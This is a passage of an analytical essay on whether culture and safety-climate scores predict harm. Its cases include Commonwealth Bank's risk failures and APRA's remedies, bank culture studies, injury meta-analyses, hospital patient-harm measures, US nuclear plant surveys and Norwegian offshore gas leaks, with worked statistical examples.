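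The bank's handling of money laundering followed a similar pattern. Under its rules, the business divisions owned the risks they created, while the risk function advised and challenged them. Yet one senior executive told the inquiry that the risk function was accountable for compliance. Internal auditors had issued three reports with their worst rating, and each time they found that ownership was unclear. In another case, a review concluded that a failed process was too complex for any person or team to be held accountable. The committee considering the review decided that complexity could no longer be an excuse.

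The bank's written policy already stated that managers could delegate responsibility but not accountability, so a lack of rules did not cause any of this. This partly supports the critics of named responsibility, because a bank can have the right documents and ignore them. But it also supports the regulators, because people inside the bank had little reason to follow the policy until someone outside started asking who was in charge.

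#### Complacency

Laker and colleagues thought that success had made the bank less alert. The bank ranked first among Australian banks on many financial measures and led the industry in customer satisfaction. Staff concluded that it was well run and naturally cautious, and they were slow to react to operational problems. The panel called their attitude "chronic ease", in contrast to the "chronic unease" that safety experts in other industries try to maintain.

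The bank's friendly culture was also a warning sign, though a harder one to recognise. Colleagues trusted one another and assumed good intentions, so they challenged one another less and consulted more people before making decisions. This left each person less accountable. A survey designer might well have counted the trust and cooperation as strengths, as the panel itself partly did.

High customer satisfaction also failed as an indicator. Average satisfaction can be high because most customers are happy with their bank, even while a minority suffer serious harm. The panel also found that managers did not always consider complaints when they designed products.

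#### Pay

Since 2015 the bank had used a rule called the "risk gate opener" to reduce the bonuses of staff who managed risk badly. Managers rated each eligible employee as having fully met, partially met or not met the bank's requirements. Employees rated "not met" received no short-term bonus, but managers had discretion over what happened to those rated "partially met".

In the 2015–16 financial year, 738 employees received the middle rating, and 457 of them (62%) kept their full bonuses. Of the 281 whose bonuses the bank cut, 207 lost 10% or less. None of the employees with the middle rating at general manager level or above had their bonuses cut, although auditors and APRA were warning of weak controls at the time. The following year, the bank cut the bonuses of 1,027 people, and the share of those with the middle rating who kept their full bonuses fell to 27%. The panel suggested that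 publicity over AUSTRAC's lawsuit may have driven the improvement.

The share of poor risk ratings that cost the employee money is probably one of the better accountability indicators, because it comes from existing records and measures what managers do rather than what they say. A bank could still manipulate it by giving fewer poor ratings, so an assessor would also need to track how many it gives. The panel found no evidence that the board had ever received or asked for such figures, and the bank couldn't produce some of them when the panel asked.

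The board was no stricter with senior executives. In early August 2017, before AUSTRAC announced its lawsuit, the board's pay committee proposed modest cuts that would have left the chief executive with a short-term bonus of about 85% of his fixed pay. After the announcement, the board cut the bonus to zero for him and all his senior executives. The panel thought the committee had already known enough about the weak controls to make a larger cut. Bad publicity seems to have changed the board's mind, rather than new information about how well the executives had managed risk.

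In 2016 shareholders voted against the bank's pay report, partly because they thought non-financial measures counted for too much and left too much to the board's discretion. The bank responded by raising the weight of financial measures in the chief executive's short-term bonus from 40% to 60%. The shareholders' objection is reasonable, since a board can use vague measures to overpay executives. But the change shifted incentives further towards profit at a bank whose main weakness was its handling of non-financial matters.

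#### What the bank had to do

The panel made 35 recommendations. APRA accepted an enforceable undertaking from the bank to act on them and added A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement (APRA, 2018). Unlike a fine, the increase did not take money from the bank, but it required the bank to fund more of its business with shareholders' capital, which is usually more expensive than debt.

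Commonwealth Bank (2018) set out the main terms, which gave the bank 60 days to agree a plan with APRA. The plan had to include a measurable response to each recommendation, a timetable and the executives accountable for each action. The bank also had to appoint an independent reviewer, subject to APRA's approval, who would report to APRA every three months. It appointed Promontory, a consultancy.

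APRA halved Commonwealth Bank's extra capital requirement in November 2020, after what it considered significant progress. The bank completed its plan in September 2021 and said it now had to show that the changes would last (Commonwealth Bank, 2021). After further checks of its own, APRA removed the remaining A$500 million a year later (APRA, 2022). According to InvestorDaily's *APRA removes big four's remaining $500m capital charge* (2022), that decision was supported by evidence that the bank had met every milestone in a way that assessors judged "complete and effective", and by later work confirming that the changes were well embedded.

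This is considerably better than accepting a new policy document or a higher survey score as proof. Waiting a year before the final decision also made it harder for the bank to relax as soon as the plan was finished. However, most of the published evidence concerns the bank's internal arrangements. Kavanagh's *CBA completes remedial action plan* summarises Promontory's final report, which found clearer accountabilities and a board that challenged executives more. These findings support the claim that the culture had changed, but showing that customers were safer would require comparing the bank's later breaches and complaints with those of similar banks.

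APRA also asked 36 of the country's largest financial institutions to assess themselves. National Australia Bank's assessment identified weaknesses in its risk culture, so APRA raised the bank's capital requirement by A$500 million from July 2019 to March 2024 (APRA, 2024). Westpac received two such increases in 2019, and Broker News' *APRA lifts $500m capital add-on as Westpac completes risk overhaul* describes a six-year programme, again reviewed by Promontory.

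APRA could hardly have ignored what National Australia Bank told it, but other boards will have noticed that a candid self-assessment can be followed by nearly five years of higher capital requirements. They will have a reason to be less frank when a regulator asks them for one, unless they expect to be treated more harshly for hiding problems than for admitting them. This may be one reason it is useful that APRA has also begun to survey staff directly.

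### Do the indicators track risk?

*Quantifying culture and its implications for bank riskiness* (Suss, Bholat and colleagues, 2021), by two Bank of England researchers and two academics, used unobtrusive indicators to assess culture at 150 British banks and building societies. The 20 indicators came from six sources and included how punctually and accurately a bank submits data to the regulator, customer complaints, internal fraud, and the mix of ages and sexes in senior jobs. The researchers scaled each indicator from 0 to 1 and took a simple average.

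For the outcome, they used a standard measure of how far a bank is from insolvency:

z = (return on assets + equity / assets) / standard deviation of return on assets

If a bank earns 1% on its assets, has equity worth 7% of them, and has a return with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, its z-score is (1 + 7) / 0.8 = 10. Its return would have to fall by ten standard deviations to wipe out its equity.

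Suss and colleagues compared each bank's culture score with its z-score two years later, controlling for the bank's size and balance sheet. The z-score is an estimate of the risk of failure based on accounting figures. An improvement of one standard deviation in culture was associated with about 25% less risk, and banks two standard deviations below average had about a 50% higher risk of failure. The result is predictive because culture was measured first, but the study doesn't count actual bank failures.

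The two-year gap also doesn't rule out the possibility that risky finances shape culture. If a bank's culture and finances both change slowly, its culture score two years ago is almost the same as its score today. To address this, the researchers matched otherwise similar banks and used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects culture but should influence risk only through culture. On this basis, Suss, Bholat and colleagues' working paper, *Organisational culture and bank risk* (2021), claims that poor culture leads to substantially higher risk. That may be true, but no statistical test can fully confirm that an instrument affects risk only through culture.

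A more specific problem is that the culture score includes measures of risk. Suss and colleagues count it against a bank if supervisors have imposed a capital add-on, like the one at Commonwealth Bank, or if its assets have high risk weights, which are regulatory estimates of how risky those assets are. Supervisors impose add-ons on banks that worry them, so the score partly reflects the regulator's own forecast of risk. An add-on could also bias the result the other way, because it requires the bank to hold more equity, which raises its z-score. The finding would be more convincing if it held with these indicators removed.

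The number of whistleblowers who contact the regulator is also ambiguous, for the same reason as the number of near-miss reports. Suss and colleagues warn that banks may manipulate the indicators once they know regulators are monitoring them. Whether paperwork arrives on time would be one of the easier indicators to manipulate.

*Does Corporate Culture Affect Bank Risk-Taking?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Sila, 2023) uses data on individual loans, which are closer to the decisions that culture is supposed to influence. Banks with aggressively competitive cultures approved more applications, lent to weaker borrowers, attached fewer conditions to their loans and lost more money on them. Banks that emphasised control and safety did the opposite. Because losses come after lending, these findings link culture to later harm as well as current behaviour. They don't show that a regulator could reduce losses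 by changing a bank's culture, because a bank that wants to take more risk may choose competitive people for that purpose.

Several other results are only concurrent, meaning that the score and the outcome describe roughly the same time. *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions*, an interim report from an Australian project, covers 113 business units in three large banks. Units that combined better risk culture with sound risk processes had more desirable behaviour and less undesirable behaviour. In 95% of the units, staff shared a view of the culture, but scores differed between units of the same bank, so a bank-wide average could hide a poor culture in one unit.

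*Does risk culture matter?* compares risk-culture scores at 81 European banks with the banks' results in the European Central Bank's 2014 stress test, and finds that the two tend to agree. A stress test estimates how a bank would cope with a hypothetical recession, so this agreement doesn't show that either assessment predicts real losses.

Evidence is mixed on whether the values companies profess predict their performance. *Does Espoused Risk Culture Pay?* (Bianchi, Carretta and colleagues) found that European banks with a sounder espoused risk culture performed better between 2004 and 2017. But *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) found no relationship between performance and the values large American companies advertised on their websites. Profits and market value tended to be higher at companies whose employees thought that their managers were honest and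 that their actions matched their words.

The second result also relies largely on survey answers and profits measured at about the same time, so staff may think better of their managers because the company is profitable. It covers many industries besides banking, the companies volunteered for the survey, and the outcome is profit rather than safety. Still, it is a good reason to ask employees about their managers' conduct instead of counting the official values on a company's website (accountability was one of Commonwealth Bank's five).

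## Do culture scores predict injuries to workers and harm to patients?

Injuries at work and harm to hospital patients are common enough to count, so they are the easiest outcomes to test culture scores against. Researchers have done this many times, mostly with safety-climate surveys, in workplaces from sawmills to hospitals. On average, groups of workers with better scores have fewer injuries. But the link is modest, and it is hard to tell whether a poor climate leads to injuries or injuries lead people to rate the climate poorly.

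### What the studies add up to

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, usually giving more weight to larger samples. In this field the result is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means higher climate scores tend to accompany fewer injuries.

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies of the factors associated with safe behaviour and accidents at work. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) was narrower but separated the studies by whether the injuries happened before or after the survey.

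| Meta-analysis | What it compares | Results combined | Sample | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Individuals' climate scores and injuries | 27 | 27,639 people | −.14 |
| Christian and colleagues | Groups' climate scores and injuries | 13 | 421 groups | −.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | Individuals, injuries before the survey | 32 | 16,011 people | −.16 |
| Beus and colleagues | Groups, injuries before the survey | 10 | 251 groups | −.29 |
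| Beus and colleagues | Groups, injuries after the survey | 11 | 448 groups | −.24 |

"Groups" here means anything from a work crew to a whole company. Christian and colleagues found almost the same correlation for crews (−.38, from seven results) as for organisations (−.39, from six).

Correlations are much weaker for individuals than for groups, partly because few workers are injured in any given year. Suppose 5% of workers are injured in a year, all of them in the half of the workforce that rated the climate lower. The correlation between being in the half that rated it higher and being injured would still be only about −.23, because 90% of the workers in the lower half were not injured. Two people on the same crew may also rate the climate differently because one of them is a pessimist, and averaging the crew's ratings cancels much of that difference. Regulators would use group scores,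 so the group correlations are the relevant ones.

### Correcting for imperfect measures

Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. Meta-analysts therefore estimate what the correlation would be if both measures were perfect:

corrected r = r / √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r is the observed correlation, r_xx is the reliability of the climate score and r_yy is the reliability of the injury measure. In the group-level data that Christian and colleagues combined, the observed correlation averaged −.34, and reliability averaged about .85 for the climate scores and .78 for the injury measures. Correcting for unreliability in both measures gives −.34 / √(.85 × .78), or about −.42, while correcting for the climate score alone gives about −.37. Their published figure of −.39 lies between the two, which makes sense because they left injury figures from official records uncorrected.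 Beus and colleagues corrected only the climate scores, which moved their estimate for later injuries from −.22 to −.24.

A regulator who wants to forecast injuries should use the uncorrected figure, because she has to work with the existing questionnaire. But the correction treats official injury records as exact, which understates how well the surveys track risk, because injury counts depend partly on luck. Two crews with identical risks can easily have no injuries and three injuries in the same year. As an invented example, suppose crews average two injuries a year and their underlying rates have a standard deviation of 0.7. Luck then produces about 80% of the variation in the counts, and a correlation of −.24 between climate scores and counts would mean one of about −.54 between climate scores and underlying rates. Luck matters less for a large factory than for a crew. Still, a climate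 score may well reflect how dangerous a workplace is better than it predicts next year's injury count.

### How much is −.24?

Squaring the correlation of −.24 shows that a straight-line relationship with the climate score accounts for about 6% of the variation in injury rates. Morrow and colleagues, who studied 63 nuclear sites, did the same calculation for earlier meta-analyses and got 5% to 15% for accidents and injuries, and 18% to 37% for workers' own reports of how safely they behave.

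A percentage of variance is hard to picture, so a common translation splits the groups into halves by climate score and compares the percentage of each half with an injury rate above the median. For a correlation of −.24, this gives 62% of the low-climate groups and 38% of the high-climate groups. These figures slightly overstate the difference, because the method treats −.24 as the correlation between the high/low splits of climate score and injury rate. If scores and injury rates both follow bell curves, the figures are closer to 58% and 42%.

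Suppose a regulator has to choose which ten of forty sites to inspect first. If she picks the ten with the lowest scores, she can expect about 3.5 of them to be among the ten with the worst injury rates next year, compared with 2.5 if she picked at random. Finding one extra bad site in ten visits is worthwhile if the survey is cheap, but the low scorers shouldn't be treated as a list of dangerous sites, because she would still miss most of the worst ones.

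The correlation also varies widely around the average. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between climate and later injuries could lie anywhere from −.65 to .18, depending on the setting and the study. So the score may predict injuries well in some workplaces and not at all in others.

The choice of questions seems to explain some of this. Staff's perception of management's commitment to safety had a correlation of −.30 with later injuries and was the most consistent predictor that Beus and colleagues tested. Higher scores for safety procedures and safety communication went with slightly more injuries (.19 each), but with only four studies and 96 groups, these results could easily be due to chance. The nuclear surveys also measured mainly what staff think of management. If those opinions are what predicts injuries, a short questionnaire about managers might predict them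 nearly as well as a long one that covers everything.

### Which came first?

Most of the evidence compares survey answers with injuries that had already happened, so it is unclear which affected the other. This was true of 42 of the 53 results in the meta-analysis by Beus and colleagues. For example, if a survey at a foundry in June finds that lower climate scores go with more injuries over the previous twelve months, a poor climate may have caused the injuries. But workers who saw a colleague lose a finger in March may also think less of their managers because of it.

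Earlier researchers had usually treated studies that compare climate scores with past injuries as a second-best way to test whether climate affects injuries. Beus and colleagues argued that these studies instead test whether injuries affect climate. For groups, the climate score had a correlation of −.29 with past injuries and −.24 with later injuries. Beus and colleagues concluded that injuries predict climate better than climate predicts injuries, but they conceded that the difference is very small.

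Part of the gap between −.29 for past injuries and −.24 for later ones may come from differences in the questionnaires. Some climate questionnaires ask how dangerous the job is, and roofers will say that roofing is dangerous however good their managers are. Dangerous jobs also produce more injuries, so these items strengthen the correlation without measuring climate. In the group studies of past injuries, an average of 28% of the items measured something other than climate, compared with 4% in the studies of later injuries. Beus and colleagues report that a 2006 meta-analysis by the psychologist Sharon Clarke found the opposite pattern, with correlations of −.22 when the injuries came first and −.33 when they came later. Clarke's comparison is also imperfect because it mixed results for individuals with results for groups.

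The reasonable conclusion is that low scores tend to come before injuries, and that injuries probably lower scores too. Neither finding establishes that the low score, or the climate behind it, caused the later injuries. A site with bad stairs has falls this year and next. Suppose injury rates in successive years correlate at .5, and this year's injuries correlate at −.29 with the score. Even if climate had no effect, the score would then correlate at about −.15 (.5 × −.29) with next year's injuries, because both reflect the stairs. That would account for more than half of the −.24 correlation between scores and later injuries. A convincing study would have to show that the score predicts later injuries among sites with similar injury records.

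Studies that follow the same workplaces over time are the best evidence on this question, but they are scarce. Christian and colleagues counted 12 among the 90 studies they reviewed. Morrow and colleagues describe three well-known ones, which give mixed results.

In 2000 Zohar, whose 1980 questionnaire started this line of research, published a study of 53 work groups in one metal-processing firm. Over five months, groups with a better safety climate had fewer "microaccidents", minor injuries that needed medical attention. Such injuries are frequent enough to count over a few months. The groups also had the same owners and safety department, so differences between companies can't explain the result. But a study of one firm is limited evidence about whether a regulator can use climate scores to compare firms.

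Neal and Griffin (2006) followed hospital staff for five years. Groups with a better safety climate became more motivated to work safely. Higher motivation was followed by safer behaviour, and safer behaviour was followed by fewer accidents the next year. The climate score itself did not predict the next year's accidents. Neal and Griffin explained that climate affects accidents less directly than behaviour does, so its link with them should be weaker.

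The averages in Christian's meta-analysis support this explanation. Among individuals, climate had a correlation of .49 with safe behaviour, and safe behaviour had a correlation of −.31 with accidents. If climate works only through behaviour, its correlation with accidents should be about .49 × −.31, or −.15. The actual average was −.14. Such a close match is probably partly chance, since the figures come from different sets of studies, but it is consistent with the causal account behind culture indicators.

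Neal and Griffin's null result is also weaker evidence against a link than it seems, because the group-level analysis was small. With only 33 groups, a correlation must reach about .34 in either direction to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were −.24, a study of that size would detect it only about one time in four. The third study, by Mearns and colleagues, had the same problem. It compared climate surveys with accident records on 13 offshore oil and gas installations, and the correlations were in the expected direction but not significant. With 13 installations, only a correlation above about .55 in either direction would have been significant.

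#### How quickly a score goes out of date

A survey should predict injuries less well as it ages, because the climate at a site can change when a manager leaves or a new owner cuts the maintenance budget. Beus and colleagues found signs of this in studies of later injuries. These studies counted injuries over about nine months on average, and the correlation between climate and injuries was weaker when the period was longer. The length of the period accounted for 39% of the variation between results.

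Chance affects a longer injury count less, so the longer count should have produced a stronger correlation. The scores seem to have become outdated fast enough to outweigh that advantage. The finding rests on 11 results, though, and Beus and colleagues left open whether a score stops being useful after six months or a year. In an industry that surveys each site every two years, either would leave the scores outdated for at least half the time between surveys.

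By contrast, the link between the score and past injuries was about as strong whether researchers looked back over a short period or a long one, perhaps because people remember a serious accident for years.

### When the same person supplies both answers

In many studies, workers rate the safety climate and report their own injuries on the same form. This can produce a correlation where no real link exists, because a worker in a bad mood may rate managers lower and also remember more injuries than a contented colleague on the same crew. If better mood has a correlation of .4 with climate ratings and −.3 with the number of injuries people remember, mood alone will produce a correlation of −.12 between the two, which is nearly as large as the average correlation for individuals.

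The usual advice is therefore to take injury data from medical or company records. Christian and colleagues compared the two kinds of study and found a stronger link in those that used records. For individuals, climate correlated at −.13 with injuries that workers reported themselves and −.20 with injuries from records. For groups, the correlations were −.21 and −.42, although only two group studies used workers' own reports. So there is no sign that the link arose because the same workers reported both climate and injuries. Perhaps workers forget injuries or disagree about what counts as one, and this random error weakens the correlation more than mood strengthens it.

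The evidence on behaviour is less reassuring. In all but one of the individual-level studies that Christian and colleagues combined on climate and safe behaviour, workers described their own conduct; the exception used records or an observer. Workers' mood, or their wish to look consistent, could account for a good deal of the .49 correlation, and we can't tell from the data how much.

One-off surveys remain popular. Min, Jang and colleagues (2024) used one to study Korean workers in *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury*. *Safety Climate and Occupational Injuries in the Iron and Steel Industries* (Shabani, Moen and colleagues, 2025) reports an interviewer-led survey of 321 production workers and 50 managers or supervisors at four sites in Tanzania. Such studies extend the research to neglected countries, but they can't show whether the safety climate or the injuries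 came first, and four sites are too few to reveal whether sites with better scores are safer. In *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, Cooper and Phillips (2004) complained that researchers had struggled for 25 years to demonstrate links between climate and safety performance. Another study that looks back over past injuries adds little to what the meta-analyses have established since then.

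### Injuries that nobody reports

Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 US government audit which suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses are missing from official records, partly because workers fear discipline or the loss of a bonus if they report them. This would weaken the correlation only a little if every site missed the same share, but the share that workers report probably depends on the safety climate. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* cites research by Probst and colleagues, who found more under-reporting where the climate was poorer.

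Suppose a well-run depot has 10 injuries in a year and its workers report 80% of them, while a badly run depot has 20 and its workers report 40%. Both depots record eight injuries. The badly run depot has a lower climate score and twice as many injuries, but the official figures show no link between climate scores and injuries. If Probst's finding holds generally, many studies that rely on records have underestimated how well climate scores predict injuries.

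Under-reporting can also link culture scores to injury rates. At some sites, managers celebrate each month without an injury and pay bonuses for it. Workers there may sincerely say that management cares about safety, and may also keep quiet about a sprained wrist so that the crew doesn't lose its bonus. The site then has high scores and few recorded injuries, so a researcher who compares it with an ordinary site will find the expected correlation even if their true injury rates are the same.

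The best check for concealment is to repeat the analysis with injuries that are hard to hide, such as fractures and amputations. If the link with climate is about as strong for these as for all injuries, concealment probably isn't producing it. Beus and colleagues had too little data for this. Two results for later injuries counted only the more serious cases that American employers must record, and their average correlation with climate was −.08. Nine used broader counts and averaged −.24 before correction. Concealment could produce a gap in this direction, but the two serious-injury results covered only 50 groups in total, and serious injuries are rarer, so their counts are more subject to chance.

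### Hospitals

Evidence about injuries to hospital staff doesn't automatically apply to harm to patients, or vice versa. Neal and Griffin studied accidents to staff, and a ward could protect its nurses well from back injuries while giving patients the wrong drugs.

Some research does link climate scores to harm to patients. *Enhancing hospital safety*, a study of hospital workers, cites work by Singer and colleagues, who found fewer patient safety events in hospitals with a better climate, particularly where frontline staff gave the good scores. It makes sense that frontline staff's answers should matter most, because they see how the work is done. A nurse, for example, knows whether anyone checks doses at night. Managers may also have a rosier view, as in the nuclear industry, where they almost always rated the culture higher than the people they managed did. A hospital that combines everyone's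 answers into one score may therefore obscure the most useful ones.

*Enhancing hospital safety* also reports a strong link between climate and safety performance, with a coefficient of .62. Safety performance here means how staff work, not what happens to patients, so this is the same kind of evidence as the behaviour studies in industry. The study notes that researchers have not established that climate is the cause. Trials of ways to improve climate are better suited to that question.

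Studies of patient harm can mislead in different ways depending on how the hospital counts harm. Incident reports are the worst measure because, as with near misses, a low count may only mean that staff are afraid to report. Suppose staff on a ward with a good climate make 100 medication errors in a year and report 60, while staff on a ward with a worse climate make 150 and report 30. A researcher who measured harm by these reports would find that a good climate goes with more errors, and a hospital board that used them to rank its wards would reprimand the ward that made fewer errors.

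Infections are a better measure because a laboratory confirms them, but staff still decide when to send a sample. A careful ward that tests every patient with a fever will find infections that a careless ward misses, so the careful ward again looks worse.

Deaths are almost impossible to hide, but most hospital patients who die would have died even with safer care. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 deaths a year, safer care could have prevented 50 of them, and a much better culture would prevent a fifth of those 50. The total would fall by 10, or 1%. Chance alone moves the yearly total up or down by about 32, and a change in how sick the patients are can move it much further. To detect an effect that small, a study would need a great many hospitals and good data on how ill patients were on arrival. Finding no link between culture and overall mortality is therefore weak evidence that culture has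 no effect on preventable deaths.

The fairest way to compare wards is probably to have outsiders read a random sample of patients' notes from every ward and count the errors by the same rules. Reviewers who read a fifth of the notes from the two wards above might find 20 errors on the first and 30 on the second, which ranks the wards correctly.

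## Do culture indicators warn of rare disasters?

Nobody has been able to test directly whether sites with poor culture scores have more explosions or core damage, because there are too few such accidents to compare with the scores. Suppose an industry has 60 sites. Twenty have a poor culture and each has a 2 in 1,000 chance of a major accident per year. The other 40 have a good culture and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Over ten years, the expected number of accidents is 0.4 at the poor sites (20 × 10 × 0.002) and 0.4 at the good ones (40 × 10 × 0.001). With 0.8 expected in total, there is about a 45% chance that the industry has no major accident in that decade.

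A single accident, if it happens, is as likely to be at a good site as at a poor one. Researchers would need about 65 accidents to have a good chance of showing that poor sites have more than their share, and it would take these 60 sites about 800 years to have that many.

The same arithmetic limits how much a single accident can show about an indicator. Even if a survey sorted the 60 sites perfectly, half of all accidents would happen at sites rated good, because there are twice as many of them as sites rated poor. An accident at a site rated good is therefore only weak evidence against the survey. Ten years without an accident at a site rated poor is hardly any evidence against it, because such a site would still have a 98% chance of going that long without one.

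Researchers therefore study precursors, which are smaller and more frequent events that could lead to a disaster or that reveal weak defences. But a precursor may have little to do with the disaster. Suppose a culture score has a correlation of −.27 with unplanned reactor shutdowns, and shutdowns have a correlation of .3 with the risk of core damage. If the score is related to that risk only through shutdowns, the correlation between them is about −.08. The −.27 is a real figure, but the .3 is invented because nobody knows the true value. A precursor study is more convincing when the disaster can't happen without the precursor, as a gas explosion can't happen without a gas leak.

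### The American nuclear plants

The broadest test so far uses the 2010 survey that INPO designed with the NRC's help. Morrow and colleagues compared the average score at each of 63 sites with 11 measures of the site's performance in 2010 and again in 2011. The table gives the correlations for the whole-survey score. A negative figure means that sites with higher scores performed better, and an asterisk marks a result statistically significant at the 5% level.

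| Measure | Same year (2010) | Next year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns | −.37* | −.27* |
| Allegations that staff made to the NRC | −.21 | −.36* |
| Inspection findings with a cross-cutting aspect | −.39* | −.20 |
| Of these, findings about human performance | −.28* | −.12 |
| Of these, findings about identifying and fixing problems | −.37* | −.27* |
| Substantive cross-cutting issues | −.23 | −.26* |
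| Column in the NRC's Action Matrix | −.23 | −.30* |
| Impurities in the plant's water systems | −.27* | −.45* |
| Rate of events caused by human error | −.36* | −.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −.11 | −.31* |
| Worker accident rate | .01 | −.25 |

The score correlated significantly with six of the 11 measures in the same year and seven in the next. The next-year correlations are about as strong as the −.24 that Beus and colleagues found between group climate and later injuries. This is encouraging for culture surveys, because most of these measures track how well the plant runs rather than minor injuries to workers.

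Morrow and colleagues found no significant link between safety culture and the worker accident rate in either year, and suggested that the accident rate is less relevant to safety culture than the other measures. The 2010 figure supports this, but the 2011 figure (−.25) is almost the same as the −.26 for cross-cutting issues, which was significant. The 2011 accident rate was also significantly linked to two of the survey's nine factors, decision-making (−.28) and questioning attitude (−.33). The study therefore doesn't establish that safety culture is linked to plant performance but not to injuries.

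Questioning attitude and decision-making had the most links with performance overall. Questioning attitude had a correlation of −.41 with allegations in 2010 and −.48 in 2011, perhaps because people who can't get their managers to listen go to the NRC instead. Personal responsibility was the weakest factor, with significant links to only four of the 22 outcomes, as one would expect when nearly everybody scored close to the maximum on that scale.

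### How sturdy the nuclear results are

With only 63 sites, the estimates are imprecise. The correlation of −.27 with the next year's shutdowns has a 95% confidence interval of about −.49 to −.02, so the true link could be fairly strong or close to zero. Single results can also change a lot. The correlation between training quality and shutdowns was −.46 in 2010, the strongest of any factor, but −.09 a year later.

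Morrow and colleagues also tested 220 correlations between ten scores (nine factors and the total score) and 22 outcomes, without correcting for the number of tests. If no real links existed, about 11 correlations would still come out as significant. Their table marks 97, far more than chance would normally produce, but these results are not independent, because the nine factors mostly measure the same thing and several of the outcomes overlap. Under a strict correction for the 22 tests of the total score, a correlation would have to reach about −.38. Only the correlations with inspection findings in 2010 and water impurities in 2011 do.

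The same-year results are also hard to interpret because staff answered the survey between 14 June and 11 August 2010, while the outcomes cover the whole of that year. More than five months of shutdowns and inspections came before anyone answered, so poor performance may have lowered the scores, as with injuries. Researchers who analysed staff allegations and human performance for the NRC expected influence in both directions, so they ran regressions each way (*An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture*, 2006).

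The 2010 results for allegations also depend largely on one site. It had 66 allegations that year, compared with an average of about six, and accounts for roughly 80% of the variation between sites. The 2011 results are more trustworthy in this respect, since no site had more than 16.

Morrow and colleagues then put all nine factors into a regression for each outcome, to see how much of the difference between sites they could explain together. The figures look impressive until one allows for the number of factors. With 63 sites, nine columns of random numbers would explain about 15% of the variation on average. Adjusted R² corrects for this:

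adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

Here R² is the share of variation explained, n is the number of sites and p is the number of factors. For the 2011 findings about identifying and fixing problems, R² was .14 and adjusted R² was zero. Adjusted R² was .06 or less for seven of the 11 next-year outcomes. It was higher for allegations (.39), water impurities (.15), lost production (.11) and worker accidents (.10), but of these four regressions, only those for allegations and water impurities were significant at the 5% level.

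Managers also can't use the regressions to decide which part of the culture to fix. In the regression for 2011 allegations, sites where staff gave safety a higher priority had more allegations once the other factors were held constant, and so did sites with better training. Neither is likely to be a real effect, because when factors are this closely correlated, a regression can give one a large negative weight and offset it with a positive weight on another.

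### What the score adds to existing records

The NRC already counts shutdowns and records inspection findings at every plant. A survey helps it choose where to inspect only if the scores add information to those records. If low scores merely reflect this year's shutdowns, as they may reflect past injuries, this year's shutdown count would predict next year's shutdowns just as well as the survey.

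Past performance is hard to beat as a predictor. In *Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants*, Nichols, Marcus and colleagues (1992) tried to predict six NRC indicators, including shutdowns and safety system failures, from public data about plants and the utilities that owned them. Across their models, a plant's past record was the most consistent predictor of most of the indicators. They also warned that patterns found across all plants could not predict when a particular plant would get into trouble.

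The usual way to test for added value is a partial correlation, which estimates the link between the score and later performance among plants with the same earlier performance:

partial r = (r_sl − r_se × r_el) / √((1 − r_se²) × (1 − r_el²))

Here s is the score, e is earlier performance and l is later performance. For shutdowns, r_se is −.37 and r_sl is −.27. Morrow and colleagues don't report r_el, the correlation between shutdowns in the two years. If r_el was .5, the partial correlation is about −.11, which is far too small to detect with 63 sites. If r_el was .2, the partial correlation is about −.21, and the survey might be worth having.

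The survey does better at predicting water impurities. The same calculation, again assuming a correlation of .5 between the two years, gives about −.38, so the score may well have helped predict the next year's impurities beyond what the current year's readings could. Impurities corrode pipes and vessels slowly. Keeping them low takes steady work, where one might hope to see the effect of culture, but impurities are far removed from core damage.

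Morrow and colleagues had data for both years and could have controlled for earlier performance, but they didn't do so in their published analysis. An even more useful test would be whether, among plants with clean records in 2010, those with low scores did worse in 2011, because a regulator has no other warning about plants with clean records. They describe their findings as exploratory and say that one survey can't establish cause.

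### Gas leaks on Norwegian platforms

Gas leaks on oil and gas platforms are a better precursor. A leak is the first step in most accidents that could destroy a platform, and operators in Norway report leaks to the authorities. Norway also regularly surveys offshore workers about safety, so researchers can compare the survey answers with the leak reports.

*Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) covers 28 installations belonging to one company and 2,188 survey responses. Installations with worse climate scores had more leaks in the 12 months after the survey. The score also explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did. The nuclear study didn't test for this kind of added value. However, installations with worse scores had also had more leaks in the 12 months before the survey, so the previous year's leak count might have been just as good a predictor.

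Studies of the whole Norwegian industry give similar but weaker evidence. Vinnem, Hestad and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of root causes of major hazard precursors (hydrocarbon leaks)*, found significant correlations between leaks and safety-climate indicators. They also say that several earlier attempts to find the causes of such precursors in the industry's data were inconclusive. When researchers search the same data repeatedly, a positive result is more likely to be luck, although this study was also the most extensive. Aalberg, Kvalheim and colleagues used 49,500 responses from eight surveys between 2001 and 2015, and found "some support" for the idea that safety climate predicts leaks and spills. Even that many responses did not give a clear answer, because the number of leaks matters more here than the number of workers surveyed.

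Even leaks are fairly rare. *Analysis of HC leaks in 2010* (Vinnem and Røed, 2012) reports an average of 14 hydrocarbon leaks a year in the processing areas of Norwegian offshore installations from 2008 to 2011. If these were spread at random over 60 installations, nearly four in five installations would have no leak in a given year. With so few leaks, it is harder to test whether culture scores predict them.

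A platform manager needs to know whether the survey would have warned about that particular platform. Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen (2016), in *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk*, examined safety-climate scores from before three serious offshore near misses. Only one of the three installations had scored below the industry average a year earlier. Scores had changed so little that Kvalheim and colleagues doubted any manager would have acted on the changes. Three cases are too few to show whether the indicator is weak or useless, but they do show that a correlation can hold across dozens of installations without the scores giving a clear warning at those that come close to a major accident.

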